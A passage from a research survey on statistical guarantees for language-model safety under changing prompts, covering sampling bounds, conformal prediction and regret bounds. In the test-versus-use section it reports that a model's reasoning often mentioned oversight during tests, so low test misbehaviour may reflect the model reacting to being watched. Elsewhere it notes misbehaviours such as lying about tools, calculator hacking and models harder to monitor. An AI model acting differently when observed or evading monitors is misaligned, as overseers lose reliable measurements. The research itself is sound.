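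Some of that factor may also be sampling error, since three cases of a misbehaviour in one sample and seven in another differ by a factor of more than two. The change in prompts was also partly seasonal, because GPT-5.2's conversations cover the December holidays and GPT-5.4's come from two weeks in March. Even so, the estimate covers only one change of model within one product.

The inequality based on total variation distance would have given a far weaker result. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses to old prompts, and the distance between old and new prompts is 0.01. The inequality then allows up to 1,010 cases per 100,000, which is 101 times the old rate, because the 1% of probability that moved could all have gone to prompts that trigger the misbehaviour. Guaranteeing that no misbehaviour becomes more than 2.5 times as common would require knowing that no kind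 of prompt had become more than 2.5 times as common. Williams and colleagues measured a small change in rates, but they had no such limit before the new prompts arrived.

Prompts also seem to change while a single model is in use. The researchers compared misbehaviour rates from week to week for each of the earlier models. The median variation while a model was in use was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Users did not cause all of this variation, because OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's system prompt and made other adjustments during these periods. The researchers conclude that sampling only the most recent traffic might reduce errors, which would mean that conversations become less useful as a sample within weeks.

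Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original run. The researchers studied this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, using another language model to imitate the tools' replies. When the imitator had no extra help, a model asked to pick the real continuation from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, against 50% for guessing, when the imitator had the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The result gives no upper limit on the distance between simulated and real transcripts, and it covers employees' tasks, which may differ from those of customers.

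### Old public chats as a substitute

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's traffic can use WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, drew about 100,000 of its conversations at random and had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the final response in each. They measured the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour and compared them with the rates in OpenAI's traffic, which was two to three years more recent.

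The WildChat rates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. In the direct comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic. The WildChat prompts also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although that behaviour did not exist when people wrote them. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

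For the six misbehaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the others. They also report an average error of 3.6 over a group of eight misbehaviours that includes these six. The two figures can't both be ordinary averages of the same errors, so the larger one probably reflects a few very large errors that another kind of average gives less weight, but the results for these misbehaviours are clearly worse either way. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few involved any tools.

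The WildChat prompts are therefore random draws from a specified population, and the rates measured on them are informative about ordinary conversation. But WildChat's users chose to share their chats in return for free access, and they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The comparison also covers only OpenAI's models, so nobody has shown that WildChat predicts the rates for another company's users equally well.

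### How different tests are from use

Most published guarantees and scores refer to benchmarks, and data from Williams and colleagues show how much benchmarks differ from real use. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work and labelled each as a test or as real use. It labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. It correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of ordinary tests, which included mathematics problems, programming tasks and tests for deception.

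These figures give a lower bound on the total variation distance between tests and real use. The detector labels at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from real use, so the distance is at least 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.93. The lowest detection rate comes from a group of only 360 transcripts, of which the detector missed four, so sampling error could lower the bound by one or two hundredths. GPT-5.2 wrote the responses in both tests and real use, so nearly all of the difference must come from the prompts, including system prompts, and from tool outputs.

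If the worked example's certificate of 11.9% applied to one of these tests, adding 0.93 would raise the upper bound for real use above 100%. This method cannot extend any certificate for an ordinary benchmark to ChatGPT conversations, however large the benchmark is.

The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests largely involved school assignments or users trying out the model. Models also react to such signs, so they may matter more than the line breaks that help a classifier tell web corpora apart. GPT-5.2's written reasoning covered how people would oversee or judge its work in 62% of transcripts from tests for deception and 76% from tests for cheating on tasks, compared with 0.12% in real use. A low rate of bad behaviour in such tests could partly be a reaction to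 signs that somebody is checking.

Simulated conversations were much closer to real use on this measure, with 5.12% labelled as tests. The difference between the two rates gives a lower bound of only 0.003 on the distance between the distributions. However, the detector was designed to identify tests, and one trained to identify simulated responses might have found a larger difference.

### Why prompts keep changing

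Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how the English prompts in WildChat differ by time, type of user and place. They used MAUVE, a similarity score that turns texts into numerical vectors, groups them and compares how often each group occurs in two collections. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the collections match. Pairs of random samples from WildChat averaged 0.96. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, those from different types of user 0.61 and those from different places 0.05.

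They also fine-tuned models on older prompts and compared them with models whose training data included prompts from the test period. A judge model preferred answers from the models trained on older prompts in 37% of comparisons and answers from the other models in 44%, and the rest were mostly ties. When the models differed in which user group's prompts they had trained on, the model trained on a different group from the test prompts lost 88% of the time. Prompts from different groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, so the similarity score does not predict the harm from a mismatch. One likely reason is that both models in the time comparison had trained on earlier prompts. Loss rates also don't measure how much worse the losing answers were.

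New features are the most visible cause of change in what people ask. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed individual users and found that each covered a steadily wider range of topics, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o. Over time, they also raised more sensitive subjects, such as health and mental health. A new model itself changes what people ask, which is the kind of feedback studied in work on performative prediction.

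People also change how they write prompts as they learn what works. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts from different periods and found that the later ones tended to be longer and to give explicit instructions about format, while the earlier ones were more casual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Over the study period, messages per conversation and message complexity both grew by a factor of about 1.5 among Copilot's users, while messages per conversation and sentence length fell slightly in WildChat. The share of WildChat conversations that sought information fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, which by itself implies a distance of at least 0.11 between its early and late prompts. Because the two services changed in different directions, a developer can't safely assume that its own prompts will follow another company's trend.

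Even within one service, the mixture of prompts depends on who uses it. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that writing made up between a third and a half of monthly conversations for much of 2023 and early 2024, before conversational and personal uses grew. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often reused the same template. Drawing messages at random gives such users more weight than drawing users at random would. Because one person's messages tend to be similar, it also gives fewer independent draws for any claim about new users. If 20,000 people sent ten messages each, and the average correlation between one person's messages were 0.1, the 200,000 messages would carry as much information about the wider population of users as about 105,000 independent messages.

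Prompts change with the seasons and world events, and developers can predict some of these changes. School assignments presumably become rarer during holidays, and an election brings questions that nobody asked the month before. Williams and colleagues add that changes to privacy rules can alter which conversations a developer may sample, so the sample can change even if the prompts do not.

Adversaries change their prompts to make the model fail. An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats a safeguard can post it, and a prompt that nobody had sent before may then arrive thousands of times within days. The developer blocks it and attackers look for another. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 (a safety report published with the model) that it is still strengthening its safeguards against such adaptive attacks. Past and future prompts are not exchangeable here, because later prompts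 depend on which earlier ones worked.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Replaying conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can detect only failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

Williams and colleagues put a formal limit on how common new kinds of misbehaviour could be in the traffic from which they sampled about 700,000 GPT-5.4 responses. If a misbehaviour occurs once in 35,000 responses, the expected number of cases in the sample is 20, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the total chance of missing one is at most 5%. They found none and concluded that no new kind was that common. This is a guarantee for the sampled traffic, provided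 that their automated audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for that is thin, because they know of only one new misbehaviour that the audit would have found before release, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

For rarer failures, researchers have to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, does so by measuring the probability that each query produces a harmful answer. This gives more information than recording a pass or fail, because even a query that the model nearly always refuses has some small probability of producing a harmful answer. The study takes the highest of these probabilities in a small evaluation set and extends the trend to larger numbers of queries.

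Their method assumes that the logarithm of the highest success probability shrinks in size by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the most dangerous query in a hundred succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in a thousand with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds, so the method forecasts an exponent of about −2.7 for 10,000 queries, or a probability of 0.2%, and about −1.8 for 100,000 queries, or 1.7%. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

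Jones and colleagues formally assume that evaluation queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their experiments make this true by construction. They had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each dangerous substance from the same instruction, and split them into small evaluation sets and larger sets that stood in for deployment. They acknowledge in a footnote that beta-test data could reduce the difference between evaluation and deployment but would not account for changes over time. Their misuse forecasts also cover only adversaries who do not adapt.

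The assumption matters most in the extreme cases these forecasts address. If users start sending the most dangerous kinds of query ten times as often, a deployment of 10,000 queries carries the risk that the method predicts for 100,000. In the example, the worst probability rises from 0.2% to 1.7%. A kind of attack unlike any in the evaluation set could raise it by any amount.

### Past traffic as a stand-in, or a system to monitor

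One view is that past traffic is close enough to future traffic for practical purposes. The best evidence is that changed prompts caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5 for GPT-5.4, and that WildChat remained informative after two or three years. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 already includes this kind of forecast, using the observed distribution of conversations with GPT-5.4 to estimate how often the new model will break content rules. The estimates are for the model alone, and OpenAI expects lower rates in the product because other safeguards also block some responses.

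The opposing view is that deployment conditions change too quickly for a model to be certified. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) points out that a model's outputs influence its users, who then change their prompts, and that these conversations can shape later training. Zhao concludes that reliability is then "closer to monitoring a dynamical system than to certifying a static classifier."

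Zhao also gives a simple proof that some gaps can't be closed using past data. If a kind of input never occurred in the past, two worlds that differ only in the correct answers to it would have produced identical records, and no method that uses only those records can do well in both. Suppose a model fails on at most 1% of past prompts, and 10% of next month's prompts use a tool that did not exist before. Even if the other prompts follow the old distribution exactly, the failure rate could be as high as 10.9%. Testing the tool directly would narrow this range, but it would raise the same question of where the test prompts should come from.

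For common failures in ordinary chat, the evidence favours using recent traffic as a forecast, with expected errors of a factor of two or three and occasional errors much larger. Such a forecast is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will perform in future use. A guarantee would require a limit, set in advance, on how much prompts can change. The factor of 2.5 comes from a single change of model in one company's chat product, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results are no evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do. A guarantee for one stated prompt doesn't depend on which prompts will arrive, but it covers only that prompt.

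Monitoring needs no assumption about the future, because each week's random sample supports a design-based guarantee for that week. However, the results come late, and the sample has to be large. Suppose a misbehaviour normally occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, and a developer checks 100,000 random responses a week and investigates whenever there are 19 or more cases. A false alarm would occur in 0.7% of weeks. If the true rate doubled, the developer would have only a 62% chance of noticing in the first week. If the developer tracked 20 such misbehaviours and their counts were independent, at least one would cause a false alarm in about 13% of weeks.

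A developer can avoid sampling error by checking every case. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI looks for signs of misaligned behaviour in all external use of the model that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. The monitor can still miss cases, and how many it misses can change with the model. The system card also reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol was.

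## Guarantees that declare a distribution or do without one

Nobody can state the distribution of future deployment prompts in advance, but some guarantees don't require it. A developer can certify a model on a single prompt or on a specified collection of prompts. Other methods assume only that old and new data are exchangeable, and a few theorems make no assumption about where the data come from. None of these guarantees bounds a model's average error in future use.

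### One fixed prompt

Once a developer fixes the prompt, the weights and the decoding settings, the model's responses are i.i.d. draws from a distribution that the developer's own software defines. The probability p of a harmful response is still unknown, because calculating it directly would require summing over far too many possible responses.

The simplest approach is to generate n responses and count the harmful ones. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson showed in 1934 how to turn such a count into exact limits on p. If x of the n responses are harmful, the upper limit p_U is the value of p at which a count of x or fewer would have a probability of only α:

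Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) × p_U^k × (1 − p_U)^(n−k) = α

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. A matching equation for counts of x or more gives a lower limit. Using α/2 in each equation gives both limits at once, which form the Clopper-Pearson interval.

Suppose a developer generates 3,000 responses and finds none harmful. The equation becomes (1 − p_U)^3000 = 0.05, so p_U is about 0.0010. With 95% confidence, the model responds harmfully to this prompt at most 0.1% of the time. The two-sided version gives 0.12%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of 2.2% because it does not take into account that failures were rare. If n responses include no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3 million harmless responses to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

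If a sample contains no failures, the lower limit is always 0, so sampling can't show whether a failure is rare or impossible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures instead. It treats the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The method computes each response's probability exactly, so the total probability of the harmful responses found so far is a lower limit on p that holds with certainty. The search favours paths on which the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful responses. If that resemblance is a poor guide, the limit is loose but still correct.

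In one test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and any response that named one of three chemicals counted as harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at one decoding setting, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, which gave a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 4.9% for the probability of one. The tree search gave a lower limit of about 6 in 10 million. This proves that the model can produce a harmful response, but the upper limit from sampling is about 80,000 times higher.

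*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of a safe response from both sides. Suppose the search has found safe responses with a total probability of 70% and harmful ones with a total of 15%. The remaining 15% belongs to unresolved responses, which could be safe or harmful, so the probability of a safe response is between 70% and 85%. At each step, the program works on the most probable unresolved response. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order reaches a given precision with fewer runs of the model.

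They tested five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 300 prompts for each of three tasks: leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and writing toxic text. They called a prompt risky if they could prove that the probability of a safe response was below 90%, safe if they could prove that it was at least 90%, and undecided otherwise. Of the 300 toxicity prompts, 281 were risky for Gemma-3-12B, 1 was safe and 18 were undecided. For Qwen3-4B, 54 were risky, 142 were safe and 104 were undecided.

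BEAVER compares its search with a verifier that draws responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. With the same budget, this verifier proved only 52 of Gemma's toxicity prompts risky. But someone who accepts 95% confidence can simply count how many of the sampled responses are safe. BEAVER ran Gemma about 600 times per toxicity prompt, enough to generate 18 full responses of 32 tokens. Gemma's probability of a safe response was at most 32% on average. If 6 of the 18 responses were safe, the upper Clopper-Pearson limit would be 59%, far below the 90% threshold. The search is more useful than sampling when somebody needs certainty, or when failures are too rare for sampling to find.

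The guarantees hold only for responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, because the number of possible responses grows quickly with length. They also require sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. An automatic check labels responses as toxic or insecure, so the guarantees apply to those labels.

A bound for one prompt is of little use for similar prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. They also sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model answered 0.3% of the requests harmfully when it gave one response to each, always picking its most probable token. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each, 17.9% of the requests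 had at least one harmful response. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

Some of these may be the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if every response were harmless. To save computing, Angell and colleagues also sampled from a version of each model steered towards harmful responses, and corrected the result with importance weights. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but its estimates have no proven margin of error.

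### A declared prompt distribution

A developer can extend a guarantee beyond a single prompt by declaring a distribution, such as a list of prompts with stated weights or a program that generates prompts. This defines the population, the sampling unit and the random draw. Anyone with the list or program can draw from it again, and new draws follow the same distribution as long as nobody edits it.

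Wadhwa and colleagues declared a distribution by pairing each of 50 requests (32 for insecure code) with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts, written to make the model misbehave, and giving every pair the same probability. They drew 300 pairs per task, ran BEAVER on each, and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky for each of the five models. For toxicity, the lower limit is 14% for Qwen3-4B and at least 83% for the three worst models.

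These lower limits are valid even though some prompts remained undecided, because the calculation counts those prompts as not risky. An upper limit would have to count them as risky. In Qwen3-4B's toxicity sample, the true share of risky prompts could be from 18% to 53%. Because all the pairs come from 50 requests, the sample also supports only weaker claims about new kinds of request than 300 draws would suggest.

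Whether the certificate matters in practice depends on how often users send such prompts. Evidence of failure carries over to deployment more easily than evidence of success. If one deployment prompt in 1,000 came from the declared privacy distribution, at least 0.042% of all deployment prompts would be risky, regardless of the other 999. If the model had instead passed on nearly every prompt from that distribution, the result would not limit how often it failed on the other 999.

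A declared distribution has to be precise enough for a program to sample from it. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying systems built on language models, includes a prompt that tells a model to turn a plain-English specification into a Python script that does the sampling and prints a Clopper-Pearson interval. Two scripts written from a phrase such as "typical medical questions" could sample very different populations, so the published script and its data files define the distribution better than the phrase does.

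Publishing the distribution lets developers train on it. The certificate remains valid for a model trained this way as long as someone draws new prompts after training, but a low failure rate is then weaker evidence that the model handles other prompts well. The declaration must also include the system around the model, such as its decoding settings and system prompt, as it does in Lamb and colleagues' certificate for safety judges.

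### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers to each question and guarantees that the set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any model, but the sets must be larger when the model is bad.

The usual version of conformal prediction needs n calibration questions with known answers that were not used in training. Each question gets a score for how badly its correct answer fits the model's prediction, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer. For sets that contain the correct answer to a share 1 − α of new questions, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. The set for a new question contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

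With 99 calibration questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85, so that the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives four answers probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two.

The proof assumes only that the new question is exchangeable with the 99 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90% (or slightly more if there are ties). The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate or the distribution to be known.

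The 90% is an average over questions and over possible calibration sets. For example, 100% coverage on the easiest 80% of questions and 50% on the rest would meet the target. For a particular set of 99 calibration questions, the long-run coverage is usually within a few percentage points of 90%, but it can be lower. The method also doesn't bound the model's error rate. If the model is guessing, the prediction set may contain every possible answer.

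Exchangeability fails when data drift over time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration item a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, usually smaller for older items, and prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ( Σ wᵢ × dᵢ ) / ( 1 + Σ wᵢ )

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with item i and the new item swapped. If the items are independent, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the total variation distance between the distributions of those two items.

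Suppose that the distribution moves by 0.001 with every item, so that an item 100 places back has t = 0.1. With 1,000 calibration items, equal weights and a 90% target, the formula guarantees coverage of only about 23%. If each item instead gets 95% of the weight of the next newer one, the guarantee rises to about 86%, but the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 39. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that coverage varies much more from one calibration set to another when the effective sample is smaller.

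In Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below their 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted ones stayed close to it. The theorem doesn't supply a limit on how fast a distribution drifts, so the developer has to assume one before the formula gives a number. Barber and colleagues also prove a version that compares only the scores. Its distances can be much smaller, because a change in what people ask may leave the scores almost unchanged.

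### Conformal prediction on language models

Most tests on language models use multiple-choice questions. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and the trained models the same and varied only the temperature and the number of bits used to store each weight. They tested 12 combinations of these settings on eight small models.

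On a hard multiple-choice benchmark with a 90% target, coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings differed, it averaged 63.9%, with a worst case of 50.8%. For example, if the correct answer has a quarter of the most likely answer's probability at a temperature of 2, it has only 1/256 of it at 0.5. A threshold chosen at the higher temperature can therefore exclude many correct answers at the lower one.

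A developer can avoid this by calibrating separately for every combination and using the highest threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this gives the target coverage for each combination, but it makes the sets larger. The size of the problem varied widely between models and benchmarks, and a mismatch sometimes raised coverage above the target.

Changing the questions can do as much damage. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a model answers only when its stated confidence passes a threshold meant to keep its error rate on answered questions to at most 20%. The researchers chose thresholds on ARC, a set of school science questions, and applied them to TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Without further adjustment, error rates there ranged from 21% to 51% across five models.

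Similar failures occur in longer text. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studied guarantees on the share of true claims in answers from models that look up documents. These guarantees often failed on all three test sets when the calibration data came from a different source than the test data.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons besides changing prompts to doubt exchangeability for a deployed model, which are changes in the documents the model looks up and feedback from its tools. It recommends using methods for dependent or drifting data rather than giving up on conformal prediction.

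In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so the steps are not independent draws and standard PAC theory does not apply to them directly. They also argue that random token choices make the i.i.d. assumption untenable, since the same instruction can lead to different plans. This second claim is too strong, because whole runs of a frozen model can still be independent draws.

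*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related point that applying conformal prediction separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run. With 90% coverage at each of 20 steps, every run could contain a miss. If the misses were independent, only 12% of runs would have none. Raising per-step coverage to 99.5% would guarantee that at least 90% of runs have no miss, even if the steps depend on one another. But the guarantee for step 15, for example, would need calibration data from step 15 of earlier runs under the same conditions. Scoring whole runs is simpler, and 200 runs then count as 200 draws, however many steps each has.

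Bensalem and colleagues suggest martingale bounds and weighted conformal prediction as partial remedies. They want separate checks on the user's intent, the state of the environment and the physical execution of each action. If each check holds with probability 99%, all three hold with probability at least 97%, whether or not their failures are related. Nobody has yet extended the statistical methods to estimate such probabilities for a layered system, and replacing the model would require new estimates.

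### Regret bounds for arbitrary sequences

Online learning theory can do without a distribution. In its standard setting, a learner faces T rounds and has N experts, which could be people, models or fixed rules. In each round, the learner picks an expert to follow and then sees every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1. An opponent may choose any losses, as long as it doesn't know the learner's random choice for the current round. The regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert, which nobody can identify until the end.

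A learner can keep the regret small by picking experts at random and favouring those that have done well. An expert with past loss L gets a weight of exp(−ηL), where η sets how quickly the learner abandons bad experts. The expected regret is then at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term accounts for the regret from starting without knowing which expert is best, and the second for the regret from reacting to each round's losses. They are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the standard bound √(T × ln N / 2).

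With 1,000 rounds and 100 experts, ln N is about 4.6 and η is about 0.19. Each term is then about 24, so the learner makes at most about 48 more errors on average than the best expert. The bound grows with the square root of T, so the bound on excess errors per round falls from 4.8% over 1,000 rounds to 2.4% over 4,000. The only randomness is in the learner's choices, so this is a design-based guarantee.

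An operator could use this method to choose among 100 system prompts for a chatbot, and the bound would hold however users behaved. But it limits the expected number of failures only relative to the best prompt's total. If the best prompt fails in 300 of 1,000 conversations, the operator can expect at most 348 failures. If every prompt fails every time, the learner does too, and the bound still holds.

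The comparison also takes the sequence of conversations as given, so the regret does not account for the different questions users might have asked if the best system prompt had been in use from the start.

The same approach works for prediction sets. Barber and colleagues describe a method by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès that compares the coverage so far with the target and makes the sets larger or smaller accordingly. The long-run average coverage approaches the target for any sequence. However, a program that gives every possible answer 90% of the time and no answers otherwise also has 90% coverage, so a user still has to check how informative the sets are.

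### Language generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, apply this kind of reasoning to generating text. In their model, a language is any infinite set of strings, and the algorithm starts with a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An opponent secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must output a string it hasn't seen, and it gets no feedback on whether the output was correct. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs belong to the secret language.

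"Language Generation in the Limit", by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, proves that for every countable list of candidate languages (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), a single algorithm can see examples from a secret language on the list and eventually generate only new strings that belong to it. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had earlier shown that identifying the secret language is impossible for many such lists.

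An example with two candidates shows why generating is easier. One language contains all strings, and the other contains only strings of even length. While the opponent has revealed only even-length strings, the algorithm can't tell which language it is facing, but it can still generate an unseen string of even length, which belongs to both. In general, the algorithm keeps a sequence of candidates that fit the examples so far and moves to narrower ones as examples arrive.

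As the algorithm narrows the candidates, it may end up producing only a small part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, where a generative model produces only a few kinds of output, and describe a tension between valid output and broad output. A chatbot that wrote only "Good morning" with varying numbers of exclamation marks could satisfy the theorem if all those strings were in the language.

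Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, measured how much of a language a generator can cover if it forgets most examples. Their generators output an infinite set of strings at each step. With ten candidate languages and no memory of earlier examples, the best possible guarantee is that the generator repeatedly covers 1/126 of the target language, though not necessarily at every step. Remembering any number of the latest examples does not improve this, because an opponent can fill the gaps between informative examples with uninformative ones. If the generator can choose which examples to keep, keeping five raises the guarantee to 1/6 and keeping eight raises it to full coverage.

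The theorem also gives no bound on how long the algorithm takes to stop making mistakes. In *No-Regret Language Generation*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2026) consider languages that each contain all but a finite set of strings. There are countably many such languages, so the 2024 algorithm eventually stops making mistakes. But for any number of rounds T, the excluded set could contain every string the algorithm produced in those rounds, making all T outputs wrong.

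Guarantees that do without a distribution limit the number of mistakes for every language consistent with the examples. Such a limit exists if the list of languages has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible online predictor. The number of wrong outputs then grows only logarithmically with T. If the examples fit none of the languages, a regret bound replaces this limit and grows roughly with the square root of T.

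Other work allows errors to continue forever at a limited rate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that for any error rate above zero, some collection of languages can be generated at that long-run rate but no lower. For some collections, an opponent can prevent an algorithm from ever producing a correct string. All these collections are uncountable, but the languages that computer programs can recognise form a countable collection, which the 2024 theorem already covers.

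Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem replaces an assumption about the distribution with the assumption that the true language is on a list of candidates, and its guarantee depends heavily on that list. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) returns to i.i.d. examples but lets them come from any distribution, which need not match any language on the list. In this setting, for every generator there is a distribution on which it almost always fails at infinitely many sample sizes. If the list is finite and the distribution can produce every string of at least one language on it, the error rate can fall exponentially with the number of examples.

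Unlike a risk bound, these results concern only which strings belong to a language. They involve no probabilities over strings and no user questions. If the language is everything people write, it includes false statements, so producing them does not count as a mistake.

### What each route costs

Wadhwa and colleagues could certify 300 individual prompts, with responses of at most 32 tokens, in under 25 minutes on one graphics processor (two for the largest model), or about 5 seconds per prompt. At that speed, a million prompts would take about two months, and any change to the weights would mean starting again. With a declared distribution, the developer can test a sample of a few hundred prompts instead, but then needs access to real traffic to show that users send similar prompts.

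Conformal prediction and confidence thresholds need recent questions paired with correct answers, and they may guarantee only a loose error limit. In the study of confidence thresholds, only three combinations of model and benchmark could be certified at an error limit of 20%, and none at 10%.

Regret bounds require feedback on every expert after every round. An operator who sees only how the chosen system prompt performed has to try the others over many rounds, and the standard bound rises to √(2 × T × N × ln N). For N = 100 system prompts and T = 1,000 conversations, the bound allows about 960 extra errors, which is almost no guarantee. Generation in the limit needs no feedback, but the algorithm cannot determine whether it has made its last mistake.
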